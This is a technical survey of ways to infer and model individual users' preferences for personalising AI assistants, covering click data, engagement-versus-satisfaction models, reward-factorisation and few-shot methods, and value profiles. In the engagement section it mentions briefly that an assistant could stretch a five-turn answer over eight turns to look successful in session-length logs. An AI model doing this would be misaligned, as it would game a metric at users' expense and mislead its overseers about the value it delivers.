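Unlike a click, an explicit statement can contain a reason and a condition, but users often have no preference to state yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, and questioned them about ten features such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation.

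The study counted any written answer as a preference, so participants may have made up some of their preferences on the spot. It is still good evidence that people can care about things they don't mention. A user who has never asked for sources may not know that the assistant can supply them. Saracay and colleagues also found that the sweater's intended gender was the only feature that drew the same kind of response from everybody. Developers therefore can't draw up one list of questions that all users can answer unaided.

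### Clicks and the inversion problem

Imagine a smart pantry that orders food based on what its owner eats. The owner finds Doritos hard to resist, so they buy only small bags to limit how much they eat. The pantry records that the owner finishes every bag, so it orders bigger ones. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan use this case to explain what they call an inversion problem. The goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference, which the data don't measure, so somebody has to infer it from behaviour. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine's crew know only how long an echo took to return. To turn that time into a distance, the crew need the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity, and they can't learn it by collecting more echoes. Similarly, more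 clicks make the next click easier to predict, but they don't show how wants turn into clicks. This unknown process, which turns wants into actions, is what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner.

Psychology can sometimes help in interpreting a user's history. People tend to click on search results near the top even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this position bias by tracking people's eyes, and search engineers used the result to improve their rankings without a full theory of how searchers think.

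Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook with more troubling results. For white users in the United States, the Feed algorithm ranked posts by their Black friends lower, and the reverse held for Black users. Yet users seemed to value both groups of friends equally when the auditors asked how much they wanted to see particular posts. Two other findings suggest that users weren't just giving the respectable answer, and that the Feed had learned from quick reactions they would not have endorsed. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, which learns from slower decisions, didn't show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

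The audit also suggests comparing quick signals with slow ones. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or writing a comment. If a user clicks on many celebrity stories and finishes few, the clicks are poor evidence of what they like to read. A developer could give the slower signals more weight, though Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn that a less biased signal is still biased. They also propose surveying a small sample of people and using the answers to interpret everyone's clicks. That works well for a platform as a whole, but applying it to one person assumes that they resemble the people surveyed, and modelling individuals was supposed to avoid that assumption.

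### How more use can mean less satisfaction

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the mistake in the pantry example. It describes a person with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective, who goes through a series of items such as posts or videos. The platform's goal is to please its users rather than to make a profit, but its only data is how many items they consume.

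The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as that side is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing during one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more. Once its interest ends, later items in the session are worth nothing to it.
- m is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to go on to the next one, whether or not the reflective side wants it. (The paper writes this as p and calls it "moreishness".)

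A session then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The second lasts as long as the impulses do, which is m/(1 − m) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives:

Expected items = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

Expected satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

Set W at 1 and start with v = 2, q = 0.8 and no impulses. The person consumes five items and gains 1 from each. Suppose the platform tries three changes, each of which lengthens the average session to eight items.

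| Version | v | q | m | Items | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Takes longer to give people what they came for | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Average session length doesn't distinguish between these changes, though one makes the person better off and the other two make them worse off. The change in the last row can happen without any weakness of will. An assistant could cause it by spreading a five-turn answer over eight turns, which would look like success in a log of conversation lengths.

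If the platform keeps making its items more tempting, use rises until m reaches 5/6, where the user consumes ten items and gets nothing out of the visit. Above 5/6, the user is better off staying away, so use drops to zero. The platform would see its usage numbers rise steadily until the user quit.

Asking people how satisfied they are helps, but the developer has to compare their answers across versions. In the model, average satisfaction with the more tempting version is 1 after a session of one item and about 1.7 after a session of eight. Longer sessions look better because they include some in which the person's interest lasted. A survey of this version alone would miss the harm, which appears when its average of 2 is compared with the earlier average of 5.

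The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues take a side on a question that philosophers dispute by treating the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. This suits the owner of the pantry, but it suits less well a user who happily reads gossip every evening and would rank it below the news if asked.

### What happens when a system counts clicks

The simplest way to read a history is to count the user's actions and take the most frequent as their preference. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on browsing histories. An AI agent browsed live websites as 200 invented users, each with fixed preferences, such as mystery novels on a library site. The agent expressed each preference in several sessions by clicking on categories or filters, but picked a different item each time. A test request then left the preference out, as in "Find me a book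 in the genre I usually enjoy", and the method being tested had to identify the preference from the raw log.

Counting the most frequent actions in a browsing history found the right preference for 6.9% of requests involving one website and 13.2% of those involving two or three, because the most frequent actions are clicks on search buttons, cookie banners and menus. When Yang and colleagues supplied only the relevant sessions, the figures rose to 41.4% and 39.9%. They reached 86.0% and 77.6% only when the method was also given the type of preference to look for, such as a genre. Without that hint, it couldn't determine which of two habits on the same site applied. For example, one user regularly clicked both "Mystery" and a filter for films rated above 6.0, and both reflected real tastes.

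Counting is easy once someone has decided which sessions matter, which acts express a taste, and which taste is in question. A language model that had to make those decisions without hints scored 61.9% and 67.0%. The same difficulty would arise in a chat history, where the most frequent message might be "thanks" or "continue".

Real histories are probably harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues gave each user a single stable preference of each type and prevented conflicting ones. Their sessions were similar to those of real online shoppers in length (a median of 9 events against 8) and in how often users returned to a page. But they had first removed one-click visits from the real data, and those visits likely include careless behaviour.

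### When ratings and choices disagree

The form of a question can also affect the answer, as the old experiments with gambles showed. In *Peering Through Preferences*, an early study with language models, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgments of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, in two formats. In one, annotators scored single replies from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two replies and chose the better one or called a tie. Bansal and colleagues then converted the scores into comparisons, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a preference for the first reply. The two formats gave different results for about 60% of the 500 pairs.

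This figure makes the problem look bigger than it is. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen when two decent replies both score 6. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's choices with the majority view of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, agreement between the two formats was 63.1%. Changing the format made about as much difference as changing the annotator, so the data can't show how often a new format would change one person's mind.

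Their second experiment is better evidence that format matters. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using judgments from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0, so which model did better depended on how people were asked to judge.

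A user's scores and their choices in comparisons should be recorded as different kinds of evidence. If the user prefers short replies in comparisons but gives long ones higher scores, pooling the two will make the user seem indifferent to length.

### Features that occur together and replies the user never saw

Short replies tend to be blunt because tactful phrasing takes more words. In the running example, the shorter reply was the less blunt one in only three of the ten pairs. A longer history won't help much in telling whether the user prefers short replies or blunt ones if the shorter reply is almost always the blunter one too.

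Suppose the history grows to 100 pairs, and the shorter reply is also the blunter one in 95 of them. If the modeller codes each feature as +1 or −1, depending on which reply has more of it, the correlation ρ between shortness and bluntness is (95 − 5)/100 = 0.9. In a linear model, this correlation multiplies the variance of each feature's estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.3. The modeller therefore learns as much about length from these 100 pairs as from 19 pairs in which the features varied independently.

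Even pairs written to separate the two may not do so cleanly, because shortening an answer usually removes examples and caveats. A user who picks the longer version may only have wanted the examples.

A choice shows only what the user preferred among the options offered. If the assistant always offers one 80-word reply and one 150-word reply, and the user picks the shorter one eight times out of ten, we still can't tell whether 20 words would be too few. A writer who picks the kinder of two harsh reviews may have wanted something harsher than either, or much gentler. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that people explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy variety. A system that learns from those choices offers a narrower range, which then limits the user's next choices.

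### Selecting records that separate the explanations

Bayes' rule shows why varied choices are better evidence than a large number of similar ones. Under the rule, the probability of an explanation given the choices is proportional to the explanation's prior probability times the probability of the choices under that explanation. Comparing two explanations this way takes a line or two. *MindZero* (2026) treats inferring a user's beliefs and goals from behaviour as the same kind of calculation, but warns that it can become intractable in realistic settings, where the possible mental states are endless and testing each one means working out what a person in that state would do.

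Suppose a user picks the shorter of two replies 80% of the time on a phone. They may have a lasting taste for short text and do the same everywhere, or they may want short text only on a phone and pick the shorter reply 50% of the time at a desk. Choices made on the phone are equally probable under both explanations, so even a thousand of them would not change the odds. If the user then makes three comparisons at a desk and picks the shorter reply each time, that result has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 under the first explanation and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second. It therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about four in favour of a lasting taste.

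A modeller with room for twenty records should therefore draw them from different tasks, devices and months rather than take the latest twenty. Including the whole history can do harm, since every method that Yang and colleagues tested got worse as histories grew. One method's success rate at finding a page the user had visited before fell from 34% to 4%. Old records may also describe someone who has since changed, so each record needs its date.

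The phone example works only if the log records which device the user was on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a similar gap in medicine. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no system for automating medical judgments that accounts for fatigue, and most such systems don't even collect the hours worked. For an assistant, a useful record of a choice would include the task, the device, the time, the replies the user turned down, the order in which all the replies appeared, and whether the user was scoring or comparing them. Keeping such records means storing more about the user's life, which some users will reasonably refuse.

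Finally, the modeller should keep some records out of the fitting and use them as a test. A system that searches many features will often find a lopsided split even when a user chooses at random, but once the feature and direction are fixed, chance will seldom reproduce that split in fresh pairs. The test can miss a real preference, since a user who picks the shorter reply 80% of the time would pick it in at least eight of ten fresh pairs in only about two tests out of three. Fresh pairs also can't expose a mistake that they share with the old ones. If every record comes from the phone, the held-out records will appear to confirm a lasting taste for short text whether or not the user has one, so some of them should come from a device or task that wasn't used in the fitting.

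## Fitting a numerical preference model to a few choices

Even twenty well-chosen records are too few to train a separate reward model for one person. Most reward models use a language model to turn a prompt and a reply into an embedding, a list of numbers, and score the reply with a weighted sum of those numbers. An embedding often has thousands of numbers, and each needs a weight. With more weights than comparisons, many different sets of weights will almost always reproduce every choice the user made, even if the user chose by tossing a coin. These sets will give different predictions for the next pair. Practical methods therefore also use data from other users.

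### Pulling an estimate towards other users

Borrowing is simplest with a single preference. Suppose that other users pick the shorter reply 55% of the time, and that this user picked it in eight of ten pairs. A modeller can treat the knowledge about other users as if it were earlier data on this one. If that knowledge is worth 20 observations, it counts as 20 imaginary pairs in which the user picked the shorter reply 11 times. The estimate is then

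(11 + 8) / (20 + 10) = 63%

instead of 80%. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks the distance between one person's record and everyone else's. The pull gets weaker as the record grows. If the user had picked the shorter reply in 80 of 100 pairs, the same prior knowledge would give (11 + 80) / (20 + 100) = 76%.

The prior should be stronger when people differ less. If everybody had nearly the same taste for length, eight out of ten would mostly be luck, and the modeller should largely ignore it. Suppose users' true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with mean m and standard deviation s. The prior then counts as much as m(1 − m)/s² − 1 observations.

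| Standard deviation of users' true rates | Prior worth | Estimate after 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 98 observations | 57% |
| 11 points | About 20 observations | 63% |
| 25 points | 3 observations | 74% |

The modeller has to estimate that standard deviation from other users' records, which are noisy too. If every user had a true rate of exactly 55%, their observed shares over ten pairs would still have a standard deviation of 16 points by chance. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 11 points, that of the observed shares would be 19. The modeller needs records from roughly a hundred users or more to tell 19 from 16.

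Shrinkage lowers the average error across users, but it can make the estimate worse for an unusual one. If other users picked the shorter reply only 30% of the time, the estimate for this user would be (6 + 8)/30, or 47%. An assistant that followed this estimate would keep offering longer replies to someone who had picked the shorter one in eight of ten choices. Shrinkage also reduces only the error due to chance. If the user made all 100 choices on a phone, the 76% still describes only their preference on a phone.

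### Shared reward directions with a few weights per user

A reward model has to handle many preferences at once, including some that nobody thought to name. One solution is to learn a few common ways of scoring replies and let users differ only in how much weight they give each:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of prompt x and reply y. The matrix V turns the embedding into a handful of scores, and w_u contains user u's weight on each score. Developers learn V once from many users' choices. For a new user they only have to find w_u, which may contain as few as two numbers. *LoRe* (2025) uses this structure, and so does PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025).

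Suppose the shared part supplies two scores, shortness and bluntness, and the replies in each of the user's ten pairs differ by one unit on both. In seven pairs, one reply was both shorter and blunter, and the user chose it six times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two weights must add up to ln(6/1) = 1.79. In the other three pairs, one reply was shorter and the other blunter, and the user chose the shorter one twice, so the weight on shortness must be larger by ln(2/1) = 0.69. That gives a weight of 1.24 on shortness and 0.55 on bluntness. If the user had chosen the blunter reply in two of those three pairs instead of one, the weights would swap, and the profile would describe someone who cares mainly about bluntness.

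PReF makes such estimates less extreme by penalising large weights. It looks for the w_u that maximises

Σ log σ(w_u · d_i) − (c/2)‖w_u‖²

where d_i is the score of the chosen reply in pair i minus the score of the rejected one, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, the two weights shrink to about 0.81 and 0.40. The penalty pulls towards a user who is indifferent between all replies, not towards the average user. Before a new user has answered anything, PReF therefore predicts 50% for every pair, while a shared model already reflects what most people like. In simulations, five answers were enough for PReF to overtake the shared model.

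Learning the shared scores is harder than learning one user's weights. PReF arranges the training data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. Singular value decomposition finds a few patterns that account for most of the table, and further training refines them. The method works only if many users have judged the same pairs. PRISM's participants had not, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to imitate users and supply 50 judgments for each prompt.

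The resulting scores have no labels. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves every prediction unchanged, so a weight of 1.24 on the first score can't be interpreted until someone works out what that score measures. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect the replies at the top and bottom of each dimension, and it suggested labels such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The labels were close to the attributes the team had used to create its simulated users. Even with a good label, a weight measures only how strongly someone rewarded a feature, and they may not endorse having rewarded it.

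With 40 answers per simulated user, PReF gained little from using more than six scores. Cai and colleagues used real choices by PRISM's participants and gained little from using more than two. Real people may differ in fewer ways than simulated ones, or their choices may be too few and too noisy to reveal other differences.

#### How PReF chooses its questions

PReF can also choose which pairs to show a new user. It keeps a matrix H of what the answers so far have revealed:

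H = Σ σ′(w_u · d_i) d_i d_iᵀ + cI

Here I is the identity matrix, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, which is steepest when the two replies are evenly matched. For a candidate pair with score difference d, √(dᵀH⁻¹d) measures how uncertain the prediction is, and PReF selects the pair with the largest value for the user to compare.

If the same ten pairs are all treated as evenly matched, with c = 1, the uncertainty is 0.67 for another pair in which the shorter reply is also the blunter one, and 0.89 for a pair in which the shorter reply is the gentler one. PReF would therefore have the user choose between a short, gentle reply and a long, blunt one, as a careful experimenter would.

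In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. But the calculation assumes that one set of weights explains all of a user's answers, so it gives no reason to repeat a question on another device or day.

#### Tests of PReF and LoRe

Most of PReF's evidence comes from simulated users. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two fixed traits, such as a liking for concise or verbose replies. PReF did better than a shared model on this dataset and on PRISM with simulated judgments. PRISM's participants had also written instructions for their ideal assistant. A language model, judging in the participants' place, chose replies that followed those instructions over ordinary replies 61.9% of the time. It chose PReF's replies over ordinary ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten.

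Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each compared two replies to 30 prompts, without knowing that the first 15 choices would set their weights and the last 15 would test them. In the test pairs, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that reply adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is encouraging, since the shared scores came entirely from simulated users. But no volunteer saw a reply adapted to someone else, so some of these preferences may reflect changes that most people would have liked.

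LoRe outperformed earlier methods in its own paper's experiments, especially for new users. Cai and colleagues tested it separately on real choices from two datasets. From PRISM they kept 1,287 participants with about six conversations each, and used half of each person's conversations for fitting. From Reddit TLDR they used comparisons of summaries by 40 annotators, with 50 pairs from each new user. LoRe predicted 63.0% of held-out choices on PRISM, against 64.4% for a shared model, and 68.3% on Reddit TLDR, against 67.8%. The roughly three conversations per person used for fitting on PRISM seem to have been too few to estimate even a short list of weights.

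### A hidden variable or a learned embedding for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced an approach that many later papers use as a baseline. One network, the encoder, takes in a user's past choices and produces a probability distribution q over a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that represents the user. A second network then scores replies in the light of z. In outline, training maximises

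E[log σ(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z))] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

where a is the reply the user chose and b is the one they rejected. The KL term measures how far q has moved from a starting distribution p that is the same for everyone. If a user's choices reveal little, q has little to gain by moving, so the KL term also acts as shrinkage. Developers train both networks once, and a new user's choices only have to pass through the encoder.

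Variational preference learning has to fit everything about the user into z, which is its weak point. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, it scored 78% after five answers, about the same as PReF's 77%. It levelled off at 80% after ten and twenty answers, while PReF reached 83% and 85%. On the real PRISM choices, Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than a shared model.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) does without a separate reward model. Its method, P-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant itself to make chosen replies more probable and rejected ones less so. P-DPO puts a learned user embedding in front of the prompt, where the model processes it like a few extra words that have no spelling. Part of the embedding belongs to that user alone, and part can come from a text about them. The training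 loss combines two terms:

loss = α × loss(user's own embedding) + (1 − α) × loss(generic embedding)

Both terms use the same choices, and α sets the balance between them. The generic embedding learns from everyone's choices, so the assistant can use it for a person without a history. The per-user term is the user's own embedding, and creating one for a new user requires further training. Researchers have since tested P-DPO in a large experiment with real people, which is relevant to whether such an embedding captures anything specific to the user.

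### Past choices in the prompt

A language model can also take a user's past pairs as part of its prompt, with a label on the reply that the user preferred. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, train a model specifically to make use of such prompts. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization. At each step, training picks a user, puts a few of that user's pairs in the prompt, and tests the model on a different pair from the same user:

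minimise, on average over users: loss(held-out pair | N earlier pairs from the same user)

The version that did best with simulated users uses IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the model to favour the chosen reply by a fixed margin, whereas DPO keeps increasing the margin. All users share the same model weights, and only the text in the prompt differs between them. Each choice is between two replies, so four pairs can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of user, and eight pairs at most 256.

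#### Simulated users without noise

Singh and colleagues generated 1,500 personas and had GPT-4o choose between pairs of replies on each persona's behalf. Many personas were too vague to settle a choice, so in those cases a model picked a reply at random and added a line to the persona to keep later choices consistent with it. The choices were about as uncertain as a 66:34 split before this step and a 97:3 split afterwards. The researchers also discarded any pair where the choice changed when the order of the replies was swapped.

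They found that this consistency helped the model learn. It also removed most of the difficulty of real histories, since a persona has almost no occasion noise and never chooses differently on a phone.

Replies from FSPO, built on a small model with 3 billion parameters, beat the original model's replies more often as the number of pairs in the prompt grew:

| Pairs in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
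| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

Ordinary IPO training won 72.4% of the time, so much of FSPO's advantage over the original model came from preference training in general. A version that wrote a description of the user before answering won 90.3% of the time.

#### FSPO's test with people

For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific. Participants made nine choices, which went into the prompt, and then compared replies to eleven new questions. They preferred FSPO's reply to the original model's 68.2% of the time. FSPO's reply also won 72.3% of comparisons with a model trained only to imitate replies from the training data.

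The two competing replies were similar in length and formatting and made the same number of suggestions. This made the comparison fair, but it also prevented a taste for short text from affecting the result. Singh and colleagues left out questions about values, partly to avoid amplifying people's biases, and asked about topics such as travel instead. They also used participants' age, gender and continent to select questions, so the questions alone may have given the model information about the user. The study also didn't include a comparison with a model given ordinary IPO training, the strongest unpersonalised method in the simulations. Participants clearly liked the replies, but their nine choices may not have been the main reason.

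### A starting point trained to adapt quickly

Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling keeps the weighted sum of shared scores, but also learns where a new user's weights should start. Training has two loops:

1. The inner loop starts from common weights w₀ and takes one small step towards the user's own choices: w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀), where L is the prediction error on a few of those choices and α is the step size.
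2. The outer loop tests w_u on other choices by the same user. It then adjusts w₀ and the shared scores so that, across users, one small step leads to better predictions.

This comes close to the shrinkage done by hand. Suppose the only score is shortness and other users pick the shorter reply 55% of the time, which gives a starting weight of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The user picks it in eight of ten pairs, 2.5 more than the predicted 5.5. With a step size of α = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.25 to 0.45, and the predicted rate becomes 61%. A larger step would move the estimate closer to 80%, as a weaker prior would.

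The method also gives more weight in training to users whose choices it predicts badly. Some of these users have unusual tastes that the model should learn, but others may choose almost at random, in which case the extra weight goes to noise. The adjustment made little difference in practice, raising accuracy for new users on PRISM from 64.5% to 64.9%. Training each user's weights without the learned starting point reduced accuracy to 63.1%.

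The learned start is therefore worth having, but the gain over a shared model is small. With the same embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% of PRISM choices and the shared model 64.4%, a difference of about one correct prediction in every 200. On Reddit TLDR, the figures were 68.8% and 67.8%. Cai and colleagues' main result for PRISM is 65.3%, but that version also uses newer embeddings. These results come from real people's choices, so they are more informative than larger gains in simulation. They are also consistent with a finding on two real datasets that per-user terms added nothing. Cai and colleagues tested only predictions, not whether anyone preferred the replies such a model would select. They also assume that a user's preferences stay the same.

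### Updating weights at the time of use

Putting past pairs in a prompt helps only if the model uses the information about which reply the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels while leaving the text unchanged. They counted only cases where the swap implied the opposite answer for the new pair and the model's original prediction was correct. Reward models given examples in the prompt changed only 14.05% of these predictions on average.

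The models did use the examples. In one case, adding past pairs raised accuracy on the training data from 48.4% to 97.1%. But accuracy on new pairs was only 53.3%, so the model had apparently learned shortcuts that didn't carry over, such as cues in the earlier questions. Explicitly telling the models to attend to the labels didn't reliably help, and on one dataset it reduced the share of changed predictions from 20.8% to 8.2%.

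The result is striking, but the models were very small, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and were given four pairs. When a model is right only 53% of the time, many of its correct predictions are lucky guesses, which there is no reason to expect to depend on the labels. Wang and colleagues didn't test FSPO, which has a larger base model. FSPO's rising win rates don't show whether it uses the labels, because each added pair brings another question as well as another choice. Swapping the labels in its prompts would be an easy way to test this.

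Wang and colleagues' alternative, P-TTT, writes the user's choices into the network. It makes a temporary copy of one weight matrix W in selected layers, and updates it once for each past pair:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies. The vector v points in a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the update. In a simplified version with one layer, a new reply with representation k then gains a reward proportional to

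Σ (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · k

so its score rises if it resembles the replies the user chose more than those they rejected. Swapping every label reverses this change exactly. The prediction itself reverses only if the change is large enough to outweigh the model's original leaning. In the label test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of its predictions.

The update works like a tally. For the user with the ten pairs, shortness would score 8 − 2 = 6 and bluntness 7 − 3 = 4, so bluntness would get two-thirds the weight of shortness. The earlier fit gave bluntness less than half the weight of shortness, because it accounted for how often the shorter reply was also the blunter one. Training may teach the network representations that correct for this overlap, but the update rule alone doesn't.

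With four pairs per user, P-TTT was the most accurate method on all three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, all with simulated users. One dataset has only two kinds of user, one preferring helpfulness and the other honesty. Both kinds appear in training, so the model only has to identify which kind each user is. P-TTT predicted the user's choice correctly for 75.4% of new pairs on that dataset, and for 61.3% on PersonalLLM, where each of the 120 test users has a different mix of preferences.

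### Choosing between the methods

Cai and colleagues tested several methods on real choices, and Wang and colleagues tested the same methods on simulated ones. The percentages below show how often each method predicted correctly. They come from the smaller of Wang and colleagues' two models and from Cai and colleagues' runs with the same embeddings.

| Method | PRISM (real) | Reddit TLDR (real) | Two kinds of user (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) |
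|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.4 | 67.8 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3 | 67.6 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | Not tested | Not tested | 75.4 | 61.3 |

Meta Reward Modeling beat the shared model by about 20 points on the two kinds of simulated user, but by no more than one point on real people. Simulated users follow fixed rules, and the shared model scored near chance on them, probably because those rules conflict on the test pairs. Real users agree with each other much more often, and their own choices are also inconsistent. A large gain in simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much a method will help real people.

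The methods also differ in what a developer must store and how much each person has to contribute.

| Method | Learned once for everyone | Specific to one user | Choices per user | Users in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Reward directions | A few weights | About 3 conversations, or 50 pairs | Real |
| PReF | Reward directions | A few weights | 5 to 40; 15 in the human study | Simulated, plus 28 volunteers |
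| Variational preference learning | Encoder and reward model | A hidden variable | 5 to 20 in simulation | Both |
| P-DPO | Assistant and generic embedding | A learned embedding | Whatever the training data contain | Real, in a later experiment |
| FSPO | The assistant | Past pairs in the prompt | 1 to 8; 9 in the human study | Simulated, plus 50 participants |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reward directions and starting weights | A few weights, one step from the start | About 3 conversations, or 50 pairs; 4 pairs in simulation | Both |
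| P-TTT | Reward model | A temporary weight matrix | 4 | Simulated |

For an assistant with many users and little data on each, Meta Reward Modeling has the best evidence from real choices, though a single model shared by all users would do nearly as well. PReF makes more sense when users will answer fifteen questions at the start, because it can pick questions that separate a preference for short answers from a preference for blunt ones. Both methods store only a few numbers per person, so a developer can easily reset a profile, but the user can't read it.

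FSPO suits a service that needs to keep the user's original choices as evidence. A user could look through the pairs, delete one made in a hurry, and know that it no longer affects the answers. However, the prompt is longer every time, and it is uncertain whether the model follows the labels. P-TTT scores replies about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as Wang and colleagues' method with examples in the prompt, but it still needs testing on real people. P-DPO tunes the assistant directly, without a separate reward model, but it suits regular users better than newcomers. Variational preference learning works for newcomers without any fitting, though the later methods generally predict better.

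If a developer adds the user's device to the input of one of these models, the same ten choices have to support separate estimates for phone and desk, so each estimate depends even more on other people's data.

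## Describing a user's preferences in words

A user who sees weights of 1.24 and 0.55 in a numerical profile can't tell whether they are right. If the profile reads "prefers short replies", the user can confirm it, delete it, or change it to "short replies when I'm on my phone".

Their corrections can also improve a numerical model. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model list reasons for choosing either option in pairs of films or moral dilemmas, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth. After each choice, participants saw what the system would infer from it, for example that they "love" highly emotional films, and could remove or change the inference. The fitted weights w then minimise

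prediction error + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

where w̄ holds the weights that the participant's corrections imply, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term is another form of shrinkage, but it pulls the estimate towards what this person said about themselves. In preregistered experiments with 450 people judging dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections made predictions of held-out choices more accurate. Replies from an assistant may be harder to describe this way. The named dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines but only 6% among replies from language models, and the team didn't test those with people.

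A description in words can easily go beyond the evidence. "Values honesty over comfort" covers medical advice, wedding speeches and feedback to colleagues, even if the user's history contains none of them, and it has no margin of error. A numerical weight on shortness concerns only shortness, and a modeller can calculate how uncertain it is.

### How value profiles compress a person's ratings

Sorensen and colleagues produce and test value profiles with two language models, an encoder and a decoder:

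1. They divide one person's ratings into a set for writing the profile and a set for testing it, with at least two ratings in each.
2. The encoder, for example Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the first set and lists values and beliefs that the person may hold.
3. The decoder, a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, reads the profile and a new question, and gives each possible answer a probability.

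They train only the decoder, using half of the raters, and test it on the other half. They leave the encoder as it is, partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both together might have turned the profiles into a code that predicted well but that people couldn't understand.

To measure how much a profile helps, Sorensen and colleagues look at the probability p that the decoder gave to the answer the rater actually chose. The loss is −ln p, averaged over all test questions. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. They train a second decoder without any information about the rater, and define

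information in the profile = loss without the profile − loss with it

in units called nats. On a survey of political opinions in the United States, the loss fell from 0.987 to 0.870, so the profiles were worth 0.117 nats. In more familiar terms, the typical probability of the correct answer (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 42%. When the decoder saw up to 32 of the rater's own answers instead of a profile, the loss fell to 0.829, a gain of 0.158 nats. The profiles therefore kept 0.117/0.158, or 74%, of what the decoder could get from the examples.

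The results for profiles written by Gemini, in nats, were as follows. The last column also gives the largest number of examples the decoder saw.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Demographics | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US political questions | 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 (32) |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hateful comments | 864 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 (32) |
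| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 (16) |
| ValuePrism | Moral questions | 4,500 | None | 0.286 | 0.305 (32) |
| Habermas-Likert | UK political questions | 259 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 (8) |
| PRISM | Chat replies | 1,400 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 (8) |

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that examples carry the most information, followed by profiles and then demographics, and that profiles preserve over 70% of the information on the four large datasets (the first four in the table). This summary fits the results on hate speech and toxicity, but on OpinionQA, demographics did slightly better than profiles, because a person's ideology predicts their political opinions well. The 94% for ValuePrism comes from "raters" that are each a single value, right or duty rather than a person, so the encoder had only one thing to identify.

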